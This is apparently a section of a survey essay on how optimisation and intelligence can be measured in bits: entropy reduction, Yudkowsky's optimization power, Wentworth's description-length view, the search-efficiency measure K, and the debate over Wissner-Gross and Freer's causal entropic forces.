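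Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes arranged in a ring, and a machine can only rotate the ring. If the machine rotates it without looking, the entropy stays at 3 bits. A sensor that reports whether the object is in boxes 1 to 4 or boxes 5 to 8 provides one bit of information. The machine can then rotate the ring by four places whenever the object is in boxes 5 to 8, so the object always ends up in boxes 1 to 4 and the entropy falls to 2 bits. With a sensor that reports the exact box, the machine can always bring the object to box 1, and the entropy falls to 0.

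If the machine could instead tip all the boxes into one, the entropy would fall by 3 bits without any sensor. A large fall in entropy is therefore not evidence that a system has any information about its surroundings. *Proof Explained* describes the theorem in terms of "blind" and "sighted" policies. If a policy reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, one can infer that it uses information about its surroundings. But according to *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, this information is probably necessary but not sufficient for a model of the world.

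Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines ΔH_open in the inequality as the best open-loop result over every possible starting distribution, not only the actual one. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which is 2 bits of entropy, and a machine has two levers. Lever A moves the contents of boxes 1 and 2 into box 1, those of box 3 into box 2 and those of box 4 into box 3. Lever B moves the contents of boxes 3 and 4 into box 1, those of box 1 into box 2 and those of box 2 into box 3. Without looking, the machine can lower the entropy by only 0.5 bits. If it learns whether the object is in the first pair of boxes or the second, which is one bit of information, it can choose the lever that puts the object in box 1, and the entropy falls by the full 2 bits. This is 1.5 bits more than it could remove without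 looking, but the inequality still holds. Lever A can remove a whole bit when the object is equally likely to be in box 1 or box 2, so ΔH_open is 1 bit and the limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, which the machine reaches.

The theorem also applies to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow quickly. If the uncertainty about a system's position doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least one bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

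Touchette and Lloyd write that a controller must be able to limit a system's entropy, but that controlling the system takes more than this. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to more general cost functions, which specify how bad each outcome is. *Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a forum post from 2026, also starts from the entropy theorem and moves on to goals.

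### Basins and targets

Optimisation can also be defined without separating an agent from its surroundings. On this account, a system optimises if it tends to move from a wide range of configurations, called the basin, into a much smaller set, called the target, even when something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley is a simple example. It can start anywhere on the slopes (the basin) and will roll to the bottom (the target), even if someone pushes it back up halfway through. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one slightly during play changes where they all come to rest. Nor does a satellite, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

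The ball is robust in only a few ways. A wall across the slope, for example, would stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift the ball over the wall, so the valley with the robot is a stronger optimising system. But the robot also adds new weaknesses. A tiny change to its program might break it, or make it carry the ball to the top of the hill instead. The second kind of change leaves the robot's abilities intact but gives it a different target, which no tiny change to the ball would do.

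Unlike Samengo's account, this one includes a test of what happens when something interferes partway through. It also treats the robot, ball and valley as one system, so the observer doesn't have to decide which part is the agent, but still has to choose which features to track. Suppose a mushroom grows from a spore in a sealed box of soil and air. The mushroom's final shape may be predictable, yet the total entropy of the box has risen, so its contents can be arranged in more ways than before. The target is small only if the observer tracks the mushroom's shape and ignores the heat and gas it gives off.

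An observer can also make a basin look larger than it is. Suppose a programmer adds 1,000 one-bit memory cells to a program and has it reset them all to zero at every step. The basin is now 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large, while the target stays the same size. The program seems to be a far more powerful optimiser, although it has gained no useful ability.

On this definition, any system with an attractor would count as optimising. An attractor is a state or set of states that a system settles into from many starting points. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring", because people are mostly interested in optimisation that is surprising or impressive. The ball, freezing water and growing crystals are all problems for anyone who equates intelligence with narrowing outcomes.

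### The shuffled deck

In these examples entropy falls, although little or no intelligence seems to be involved. Shuffling cards raises the opposite problem, because a dealer can succeed by increasing entropy. A thorough shuffle raises the entropy of a new deck's order from 0 bits to log₂ 52!, or about 226 bits. A common mathematical model of the riffle shuffle uses one coin toss for each card, so one shuffle can add at most 52 bits and the dealer needs at least five shuffles. A dealer skilled enough to interleave the two halves perfectly adds no entropy, and eight perfect shuffles that keep the top card on top return the deck to its original order.

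Varying the starting decks doesn't remove the problem. If they arrive in every possible order equally often, the entropy is 226 bits both before and after the shuffle. Samengo says that goal-directed behaviour requires a fall in entropy, so her equivalence fails if one looks only at the order of the cards.

A defender can still reply by tracking only whether the deck is fair. No order is fair or unfair in itself, since a good shuffle is as likely to produce the factory order as any other. So "fair" has to mean something like "no player can predict the order". If half the decks arrive stacked and half well shuffled, whether a deck is fair has 1 bit of entropy before the dealer shuffles it and 0 bits after.

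This reply depends on a convenient mix of decks. If every deck arrives in factory order, the answer is certainly "no" before the shuffle and "yes" after it, so the entropy is 0 bits both times, even though the dealer always succeeds. If one deck in a hundred arrives stacked, the entropy falls by only 0.08 bits. The dealer does the same work in all these cases, so the measure partly reflects how uncertain the situation was beforehand. A defender could insist on testing the dealer with a varied set of decks, much as Samengo would test a self-driving car from many starting points, but someone would have to choose the set.

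Choosing to ask about fairness, rather than the colour of the top card, also brings in part of the goal, but it doesn't settle which answer is better. A cheat who stacks every deck reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0 too, so the cheat and the honest dealer get the same score. The entropy-reduction view therefore requires less than naming a goal, because someone must say which differences matter but not which outcome is preferable.

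It also means that the view gives us no way to recognise failure. Suppose an honest dealer buys a faulty shuffling machine that puts every deck into the same order. If the decks arrive in random order, the entropy of the card order falls from 226 bits to 0, the largest possible reduction. An observer who follows Samengo could say that the machine's goal was to produce that order, even though the dealer bought it to shuffle cards and it fails to do so.

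*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* credits the researcher John Wentworth with a way to separate these two judgements, which is to split the pursuit of preferred outcomes into reducing entropy and making the likely outcomes resemble the desired ones. The faulty machine only reduces entropy. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also goes beyond entropy, and proposes that an intelligent system makes rare but "valid" futures more likely than they would otherwise be. Applying this proposal to the machine would first require deciding whether a deck in a fixed order is valid.

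## Measuring success in bits against a preference ordering

Saying that the faulty shuffling machine has failed requires a ranking of its possible results. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure called optimization power, which combines such a ranking with the counting of possibilities behind Shannon entropy. A process scores well only if it reaches a small set of highly ranked outcomes.

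### Optimization power

In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no other arrangement of them would be a vehicle. Most of the arrangements that could be driven would be worse than the Corolla, and a few would be faster or safer. The car is therefore not optimal, but its designers still had to find one of a very small fraction of the possible arrangements.

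Measuring the size of the target requires a preference ordering, which is a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all outcomes)

The second-best of eight outcomes scores −log₂ (2/8), or 2 bits. A score of 20 bits means the outcome ranks in about the top millionth of possible outcomes.

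The formula needs a consistent ranking of outcomes. In biology, one version of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky says we cannot interpret a system as optimizing while it goes round such a cycle.

Outcomes are often not equally likely to begin with, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of outcomes with a baseline, the probability each outcome would have if the system did nothing. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a one-in-four chance of happening under that baseline.

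### The same fall in entropy with different results

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, all equally likely under the baseline, so the outcome entropy starts at 10 bits. One process always reaches the third-best outcome, and another always reaches the worst. Both reduce the outcome entropy to 0 bits, but the first has an optimization power of −log₂(3/1,024), or about 8.4 bits, and the second has −log₂(1,024/1,024), or 0 bits.

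| Process | Final outcome entropy | Fall in entropy | Average optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the third best | 0 bits | 10 bits | 8.4 bits |
| Always reaches the worst | 0 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Reaches one of the best four at random | 2 bits | 8 bits | 8.9 bits |
| Leaves the outcome to chance | 10 bits | 0 bits | 1.4 bits |

Entropy alone therefore cannot distinguish success from reliable failure. The less successful of two processes can even remove more entropy. For example, always reaching the third-best outcome removes more entropy than choosing at random among the best four, but it gives worse results on average.

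In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky describes his measure as the negentropy of a system relative to a preference ordering. Negentropy is the amount by which entropy falls short of its maximum. If someone knows only that an outcome was at least as good as the third best, three possibilities remain. Their entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is 8.4 bits below the maximum of 10. Knowing that an outcome was at least as good as the worst rules out nothing, so the negentropy is 0 bits.

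If someone reverses the ranking, the process that always reached the worst outcome scores 10 bits, and the one that reached the third best scores almost nothing. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of ability or a different aim, as with the agent that skilfully avoids reward in Legg and Hutter's formula.

### The switch and the waste heat

Yudkowsky also uses this idea to explain how anyone can make things better when the second law of thermodynamics prevents total entropy from falling. Suppose a switch determines whether the world will be saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to "saved" removes one bit of entropy from the switch. That bit has to move elsewhere, for example into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. People care about the switch but not the photon, so relative to their preferences the entropy has fallen.

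Forcing the switch to "destroyed" would remove the same bit, but it has an optimization power of 0 bits instead of 1.

Samengo's observer finds a fall in entropy by choosing where to draw a system's boundary. Yudkowsky's reason for drawing it in a particular place is that people care about some variables and can move entropy into the others. This works only because there is so much they don't care about. He argues that the second law would make optimization impossible if people cared as much about every detail of the waste heat as about the switch.

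### Utility as description length

Goals can be linked to entropy more strictly by using a utility function, which gives each outcome a number instead of only a rank. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed that this is equivalent to making the description of the world as short as possible in a particular code.

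An efficient code has short descriptions for likely things. Morse code, for instance, has a single dot for "e" but four symbols for "q". A code designed for a probability distribution Q needs −log₂ Q(x) bits to describe outcome x. Wentworth builds Q from the utility function u, so that better outcomes get higher probabilities:

Q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

Here Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The length of the description of x is then

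−log₂ Q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x)

The agent cannot change log₂ Z, so each extra unit of expected utility shortens the average description by one bit. The action that maximises expected utility therefore also minimises the average description length.

For example, suppose a night bus can leave a passenger at home (utility 2), one stop from home (utility 1), or at the north or south depot (utility 0 each). The four values of 2^u(x) are 4, 2, 1 and 1, so Z is 8. Under Q, the outcomes have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so their descriptions are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long.

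The average description length has two parts:

average length = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

P is the distribution of outcomes that the agent brings about, and H(P) is its outcome entropy. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits needed because the code suits Q instead of P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same.

| Driver's behaviour | Outcome entropy | Divergence | Average length | Expected utility |
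|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the north depot | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between home and one stop away | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 1.5 |
| Follows the probabilities in Q | 1.75 bits | 0 bits | 1.75 bits | 1.25 |
| Always goes to the passenger's home | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 |

If the driver stops going to the north depot and starts tossing the coin, outcome entropy rises by 1 bit but the divergence falls by 2.5 bits, so expected utility rises by 1.5. The driver shouldn't copy Q either, because that would leave the passenger at a depot a quarter of the time. Compared with copying Q, always going to the passenger's home raises the divergence by 1 bit but lowers the entropy by 1.75 bits.

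Wentworth also shows how to describe any such problem so that the entropy stays fixed. Suppose an agent can settle an outcome either by tossing a coin or by rolling a die. We can describe this as a world in which both happen and the agent only chooses which result to use. The coin and the die together have about 3.6 bits of entropy whatever the agent chooses, so the choice affects only the divergence. In this description, the agent succeeds by making the outcomes more like the preferred ones, without reducing entropy.

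If utility has no upper limit, as when someone always wants more paperclips, Z can be infinite, and so can the length of every description. Wentworth replies that we can still compare two outcomes by how many more bits one needs than the other.

However, the code doesn't provide a fixed unit of achievement. Doubling every utility doubles the number of bits saved without changing an agent's choices, so taking the passenger home instead of to a depot would save 4 bits instead of 2. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* accepts Wentworth's equivalence but concludes, for this reason, that it isn't a useful way to measure optimization power.

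Another objection is that an agent can get what it wants while hardly narrowing the possibilities. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states, a quarter of which someone hates. Avoiding those states narrows the possibilities by only 0.42 bits, from 100 to 99.58. This small number is reasonable as a measure of optimization power, since chance would succeed three times out of four. But the number of bits then reflects how unlikely a success was, regardless of how much was at stake.

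### Trials and effort

Optimization power depends only on the result, not on the work used to reach it. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that if one leaves out time and resources, exhaustive search is usually the best method. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes, checking them all and choosing the best always scores 10 bits. Drawing 1,000 outcomes at random from a huge set and keeping the best scores about 11 bits on average, without any skill at searching.

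Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient optimization". He suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, or accounting for the earlier optimization that went into building the system. He calls evolution stupid by human standards because engineers need far less time and material. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he quotes two definitions that also include efficiency. Ray Kurzweil's refers to using limited resources optimally, and Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's refers to rapidly finding an adequate solution in an immense search space.

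However, dividing the bits by the resources used, here the number of guesses, oddly favours stopping after the first guess. One random guess scores about 1.4 bits, but the best of 1,000 guesses scores only about 0.011 bits per guess. The economist Robin Hanson objected that "resources" covers many different inputs, and suggested measuring how a system's output changes as each input changes.

Efficiency can also conflict with the ordinary idea of intelligence, which is why Legg and Hutter left it out of their definition. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argued that something is a resource only if an agent could have spent it on another goal. So it makes sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues one of its goals, but not how efficiently it pursues all of them together.

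Some searches also seem harder than others of the same size. Climbing a single hill is easier than finding the highest of many, even if both peaks are equally rare among the points one could pick at random. Yudkowsky replied, in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, that difficulty depends on the searcher. A program can now play perfect checkers from the usual starting position, but he thought it absurd to conclude that playing checkers requires no optimization. He preferred to treat the impressiveness of a solution as a separate, more complicated question.

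### Wealth and power

Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimization power from wealth and political power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits scored in a single domain. He developed this answer in the post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. According to a summary of the post, one has to divide optimization power by the resources needed or by the amount of prior optimization.

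The "cross-domain" requirement excludes narrow systems such as Deep Blue. It doesn't exclude wealth, because money is useful in many domains, so the efficiency requirement has to exclude it. If someone can solve a problem for $5, giving them a million dollars doesn't change the cost of their solution. An heir who spends the million solving the same problem gets the same result much less efficiently.

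Political power is harder to separate from intelligence. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Its example is Donald Trump, whose power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. A president can produce very unlikely results in many domains by signing a document. That would look like efficient cross-domain optimization unless one counts the government among the resources used.

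Even ordinary skill depends on such resources. Someone who could build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet might manage only a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky accepts that a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science, and says this is why he speaks of optimization processes instead of individual optimizers. That suits a measure of optimization power, but it leaves open how much of the result to credit to one person's intelligence. Legg and Hutter's approach seems clearer here because they compare agents in the same environment, with the same fortune.

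### Ranks and utilities

A ranking also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the baseline. An agent that always gets the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and an optimization power of 0.58 bits. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the best and the worst has a lower expected utility, 2, but a higher average optimization power, 0.79 bits.

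*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to correct this by measuring each utility from the worst outcome. It then calculates what share of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change this measure. But it is sensitive to the worst outcome, even an impossible one. In the example, adding an impossible catastrophe with a utility of minus one million raises the best outcome's score from 0.8 bits to 1.6 bits.

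One can ask for a measure that meets six conditions:

- It varies continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
- It doesn't change if all utilities are multiplied by a positive number.
- It doesn't change if a constant is added to all utilities.
- It is zero if expected utility stays the same.
- It is higher whenever expected utility is higher.
- Its value for a random mixture of two actions is the average of their separate values.

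Such measures exist, but each is just the gain in expected utility on some chosen scale. One, for instance, divides the gain by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. These measures add no information about optimization beyond what is already in the utilities. Optimization power itself breaks several of the conditions. For example, leaving everything to chance doesn't change expected utility, yet it scores an average of about 1.4 bits of optimization power when there are 1,024 outcomes.

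The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the condition about mixtures. He measures the smallest change to the baseline probabilities that would give at least as much expected utility as the agent achieved. In the example with three outcomes, raising the chance of the best one from 1/3 to 1/2 and lowering that of the worst from 1/3 to 1/6 gives an expected utility of 3. The divergence between the old and new probabilities is 0.14 bits, so the agent that always gets the middle outcome scores 0.14 bits. That agent changed the probabilities much more than this, but the rest was unnecessary. When an agent lowers expected utility, its score is negative and depends on the smallest change that would undo the loss. The agent that tosses a coin scores about −0.02 bits, so the two agents are now in the expected order.

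Difficult actions with poor results score low on Garrabrant's measure. If the goal is income, a robber who escapes with less money than an ordinary job would pay scores lower than someone who works that job, even though the robbery may have been harder. Whether this is a fault depends on whether one wants to measure difficulty or useful results.

### Choosing a baseline

These measures all compare the outcome an agent achieves with what would have happened otherwise, which can be hard to determine. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that creates the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Measured against all possible worlds, pressing the first button shows enormous optimization power, although both buttons are equally easy to press. If the baseline is instead a random choice between the buttons, pressing the first scores only 1 bit. Getting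 a taco is also easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so the baseline has to include the agent's surroundings. The commenter thought finding the right baseline was nearly the whole problem.

It can also be hard to leave the agent out. Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport through an unfamiliar city. You cannot predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. A natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at each junction. But to construct it, you have to identify the friend as an agent and forget the friend's competence while keeping everything else you know about the city. The measure therefore seems better suited to assessing a known agent than to finding one. (An observer who doesn't know the agent's preferences has to infer those too.)

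People also tend to use their own abilities as a baseline. Yudkowsky suggests that a solution seems obvious to humans if they can find it easily, even if a chimpanzee could hardly find it.

Yudkowsky says that highly optimized results are strong evidence of an optimizer, because they would be surprising without one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that the strength of the evidence also depends on what an optimizer would have achieved. If any optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one, even though a result this good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

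### Search efficiency in living things

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, include effort from the start by comparing the cost of reaching a goal with the cost of a blind search for it:

K = log₁₀ (cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search)

The cost can be measured in time, energy or any other unit that suits the system. Calculating K requires specifying the possible states, the goal states, the available moves and their costs, the forbidden moves, a function that scores states, and how far ahead the system can look. K is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance, and each additional point means the search is ten times as efficient. The measure belongs to the goal-success view because the definition of the problem includes the goal.

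In simple cases, K agrees with optimization power. If each random draw from 1,024 outcomes counts as one unit of effort, a blind search needs about 341 draws on average to find one of the best three. An agent that succeeds in one draw has a K of about 2.5, or 8.4 bits. If the agent also needs 341 draws, its K is 0. K therefore accounts for the number of trials, and stopping early does not raise an agent's K.

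Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food. A cell moving at random would take about 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to travel ten times its own length, while a cell following the signal takes about 100 seconds, so K is about 2.2 to 2.3. Another standard formula for random movement gives half the travel time for the randomly moving cell, which lowers K to between 1.9 and 2.0.

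Chis-Ciure and Levin's other example is a flatworm that loses its head in a solution of barium chloride and grows a new one that tolerates the chemical. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in the new head. They suppose that the worm needs the right combination of ten changes, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm takes 37 days, so K is about 21.

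They call this estimate conservative, but also write that K is "only as good as the null model", the blind search used for comparison. For a small brain circuit, for example, the blind search could vary the strengths of the connections, the firing rates or the exact sequence of electrical spikes, and each choice would give a different K. The flatworm's score depends heavily on the assumption that only a complete set of ten changes helps. If each change helped a little by itself, the 100,000 cells could test all 2,700 genes separately in one 30-hour cycle, and the worm has time for about 30 cycles. Trying changes and keeping the helpful ones might then explain most of its advantage over blind search.

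## Tool use and pole balancing from maximising future paths

Chis-Ciure and Levin need a specified goal to calculate K. Wissner-Gross and Freer tried to do without one, using a rule that pushes simulated objects towards states with more possible futures. Under this rule, the cart balanced its pole and a disc used a smaller disc to knock a third out of a tube, though no one had assigned either task. These simulations are probably the best-known evidence that behaviour can look intelligent without a stated goal. Critics have since questioned both the lack of a goal and the mathematics.

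### A force towards more futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have more arrangements when crumpled than when straight. Physicists call this pull an entropic force. Its size is the temperature multiplied by the rate at which entropy rises with position.

Wissner-Gross and Freer replace present arrangements with future paths, so the entropy in their formula is the path entropy S_c. Their causal entropic force is

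F = T_c ∇S_c

The gradient, ∇S_c, gives the direction in which path entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises. The force therefore points towards states with more varied futures.

The rule has two free parameters. The horizon τ sets how far ahead the futures extend, and the force is proportional to T_c, the "causal path temperature".

The force vanishes if τ is zero. It also vanishes if nothing random can happen, because each state then has only one possible future. The same is true in endless empty space, because the possible futures are the same from every position. Wissner-Gross and Freer therefore add small random kicks to their simulations, like those from a surrounding gas, and restrict each system to an allowed region.

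They then derive a more practical formula. It averages the possible next kicks, giving more weight to those that lead to more diverse futures. Diversity is counted across everything in the scene, including objects the causal force doesn't act on.

### Five cells in a row

Suppose a walker stands in one of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and will take two steps, each equally likely to go left or right. Paths that leave the row don't count. From the middle cell, all four possible paths stay in the row. From cell 2, going left twice would leave the row, so three paths remain. From cell 1, starting with a step left would leave the row, so two paths remain.

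| Cell | Paths that stay in the row | Path entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 3 (middle) | 4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 5 | 2 | 1 bit |

The rule pushes the walker towards the middle from either side. The push is a little stronger at the ends, where moving one cell inward adds 0.58 bits, than next to the middle, where it adds 0.42 bits. With a horizon of one step, the end cells have one path each and the other three have two, so a walker in cell 2 would gain nothing by moving to the centre. With a longer horizon, the walls reduce the number of paths from cells further away.

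Now suppose the push is strong enough to bring the walker to the middle from any cell. If all five starting cells are equally likely, the outcome entropy falls from 2.3 bits to 0. Meanwhile, the walker's path entropy rises to its maximum of 2 bits. A rule that raises path entropy can therefore produce the kind of narrowing of outcomes that Samengo would call a goal.

### The four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the force pushes a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Ordinary diffusion, in which the particle drifts randomly, has a weaker effect. The particle's average position also moves towards the centre over time, but its most likely position remains where it started.

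In the second simulation, the cart with the hanging pole, the force acts only on the cart. Once upright, the pole wobbles slightly, which Wissner-Gross and Freer compare to how people sway when standing. They say the pole ends up upright because swinging it to any other angle takes less energy from there than from the hanging position, so more futures are within reach. A pole that kept whirling round would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its motion.

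By their account, the upright pole has high path entropy, but its outcome entropy is low. Suppose an observer divides the circle into 36 sectors of 10 degrees each. If the pole were equally likely to end up in any sector, the outcome entropy would be about 5.2 bits. If the cart always keeps it in the top sector despite the random kicks, the outcome entropy is 0 bits. The two facts are compatible because the path entropy describes what could happen if only the kicks and the ordinary forces moved the cart. The causal force keeps acting, so most of those futures never happen.

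Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled the third simulation on experiments in which chimpanzees and crows use one object to reach another in a narrow space. A large disc represents the animal, and the force acts only on this disc. One small disc lies outside a tube and another inside it. The large disc is too wide for the tube, but it hits the small disc outside, which enters the tube and knocks the other one free. The large disc can then push the freed disc around, which Wissner-Gross and Freer describe as a sort of "play".

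The fourth is based on tests in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants have to pull both ends of a rope to bring an object within reach. Two discs occupy separate compartments, and each can push down on a lightweight handle. A string connects the handles and runs around a movable bar that holds a target disc out of reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling together would move the target much more forcefully than pulling alone. They also started the discs at unequal positions, so that a badly timed push would pull the string away from one of them. The discs lined up, pushed down together and brought the target into their compartments, where both could collide with it.

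The paper describes the forces on the two discs as independent. However, the formula measures diversity over the whole scene, so the force on one disc presumably depended on the possible futures of the other, whereas two rooks pulling a rope have no such shared calculation.

In all four systems, non-trivial behaviour appeared when two conditions held. The horizon had to be longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time a pole needs to swing through half a circle under gravity. The energy of the forcing, k_B T_c, also had to exceed the energy of the system's own motions, such as the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. Lifting a uniform pole one metre long and weighing 100 grams takes about 1 joule, so T_c would have to be above 7 × 10²² kelvin. T_c is clearly a setting for the strength of the force, not a measurable temperature.

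### Kappen's proof

The computer scientist Jeff Clune told the news service Inside Science that he would like to understand better how the simulations produced their results. The physicist Hilbert Kappen argued in *Comment: Causal entropic forces* (2013) that the published formula cannot produce those results.

The problem appears if we change the row of cells slightly, so that a walker blocked by the end of the row stays put and its path continues. From cell 1, the walker can then stay twice, stay and then go right, go right and come back, or go right twice. Every cell now has four equally likely paths and 2 bits of path entropy, so the push disappears.

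Kappen proves this for a much wider class of systems. If what happens next depends only on the present state, the path entropy is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. In these simulations, the only source of uncertainty is the random kicks. For a kick in one dimension with variance ν, each step adds

½ log(2πν) + ½

This expression doesn't include the position. Gravity or the angle of the pole can change where a path is likely to go, but not how much uncertainty the next kick adds. If the kicks are equally variable everywhere, which Kappen calls state-independent noise, every starting state has the same path entropy, so the gradient and the force are both zero.

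*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) supports this reasoning, though it does not discuss the simulations. It notes that once the starting state is known, the only uncertainty about a path comes from random fluctuations, so their amplitude determines the path entropy.

If the kicks varied from place to place, there would be a force again, but it might not be useful, because more randomness in what happens to an agent doesn't necessarily give it more choice about what to do. A boat that followed the rule, for example, would tend to head for the roughest water, because the waves there would make its path least predictable.

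Kappen allows for some exceptions, such as absorbing walls, which end any path that touches them. The original version of the five cells has walls like these, because paths that leave the row don't count. Kappen says that with absorbing walls, any interesting behaviour would come entirely from the interaction with the walls.

Another exception arises when some variables are hidden. In the tool puzzle, the random kicks act only on the large disc, and the motion of the other discs follows from its motion. Freeing the trapped disc therefore adds no randomness to the whole scene. But someone who recorded only the small discs would see more varied paths once the trapped one was free. Kappen thinks something like this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the particle or the pole. However, Wissner-Gross and Freer say they measure diversity over the whole system, and they never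 mention a need to leave anything out.

He also considers continuous time. As the time steps get shorter, the path entropy no longer converges to a finite value. One can replace it with relative entropy, the divergence Wentworth uses, which here compares the probabilities of the paths with their probabilities under some reference motion. Relative entropy can depend on the starting state, so it could provide a force. But Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify a reference motion, and a different one could give a different force.

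### What happens at the walls

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what happens when a simulated path reaches a wall. Kappen writes that all the examples explicitly have elastic collisions, in which a particle bounces off without losing energy. A bounced path is a mirror image of the path the particle would have taken without the wall, so he concludes that the bounce doesn't affect the entropy.

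*Causal Entropic Forces* never calls the walls elastic in its main text. Kappen may have been thinking of the supplement, which gives the details of the calculations. The main text does say that paths running outside the allowed region have probability zero. This sounds like the version of the five cells in which some paths don't count, and that version produces a push. The push remains if each surviving path keeps its original probability of 1/4, which gives 1, 1.5 and 2 bits from the end to the middle. But the statement about probability zero is also true of a box with bouncing walls, because no path leaves it, so we can't tell from it which version the program used.

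Kappen's mirror-image argument works only if bounced paths stay distinguishable from other paths. Suppose the walker in the row is equally likely to step left, step right or stand still. From the middle cell, one step has three equally likely results, or 1.58 bits. In an end cell, a blocked step looks the same as standing still, so the walker stays with probability 2/3 and moves with probability 1/3, which is only 0.92 bits. This difference again pushes the walker towards the centre, even though the walls absorb nothing. The exception probably doesn't help Wissner-Gross and Freer, because their paths include momentum as well as position. A particle that has just bounced is moving away from the wall, which distinguishes it from one that reached the same place while moving towards it.

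Absorbing walls could explain why the particle goes to the centre of its box, but it is less obvious how the ends of a track would favour an upright pole over a hanging one. The allowed region might also have included limits on the pole's speed or angle, in which case whoever set those limits helped to determine the behaviour. Wissner-Gross and Freer don't seem to have published a reply. Kappen's proof looks sound for the case it describes, so the simulations are weak evidence for the formula until someone shows which exception applies.

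Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, complains instead that he had already reported the main relations in a 2004 model of particles that form an elastic body. He lists his equations beside those in the paper he is commenting on, and they look alike. This is partly because the gradient of −Σ p ln p is −Σ (∂p/∂x) ln p for any probabilities p that always add up to 1. Canessa's probabilities are of states, not future paths, and his equations have no time horizon.

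### Later versions

According to its README, a public attempt to reimplement Wissner-Gross and Freer's particle in a box can't reliably reproduce the result. The program simulates random walks, estimates where they are most likely to end, and moves the particle in that direction, which is the wrong way. *Notes On Entropic Forcing* describes a Python program with a minus sign at this step, so the particle moves away from common end points and settles near the centre of the box. A missing minus sign might therefore explain the first program's failure.

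Even the successful version doesn't refute Kappen, because it uses only the end points of paths. Near a wall that particles bounce off, paths that bounce and paths that don't can end in the same place, as with the walker who can stand still. A rule based on end points can therefore push a particle to the centre even if the entropy of whole paths is the same everywhere. The blog post *Intelligence Level 2* (2014) also uses end points. For each way of steering a simulated kart, its simplest program counts the different places where the simulated futures end, then averages the steering choices, weighted by those counts.

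Other researchers apply the idea to groups. In *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (2017), agents sample hypothetical paths around them and respond to what they find. They form short chains at first, and more complex patterns appear once the sampled paths are about as long as the average distance between agents. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) still uses the causal entropic force but adds a rule that an agent pauses when it touches at least two others. Both papers model how simple agents might organise themselves. The models don't require the force to exist in nature, and they don't test whether an agent can solve a problem.

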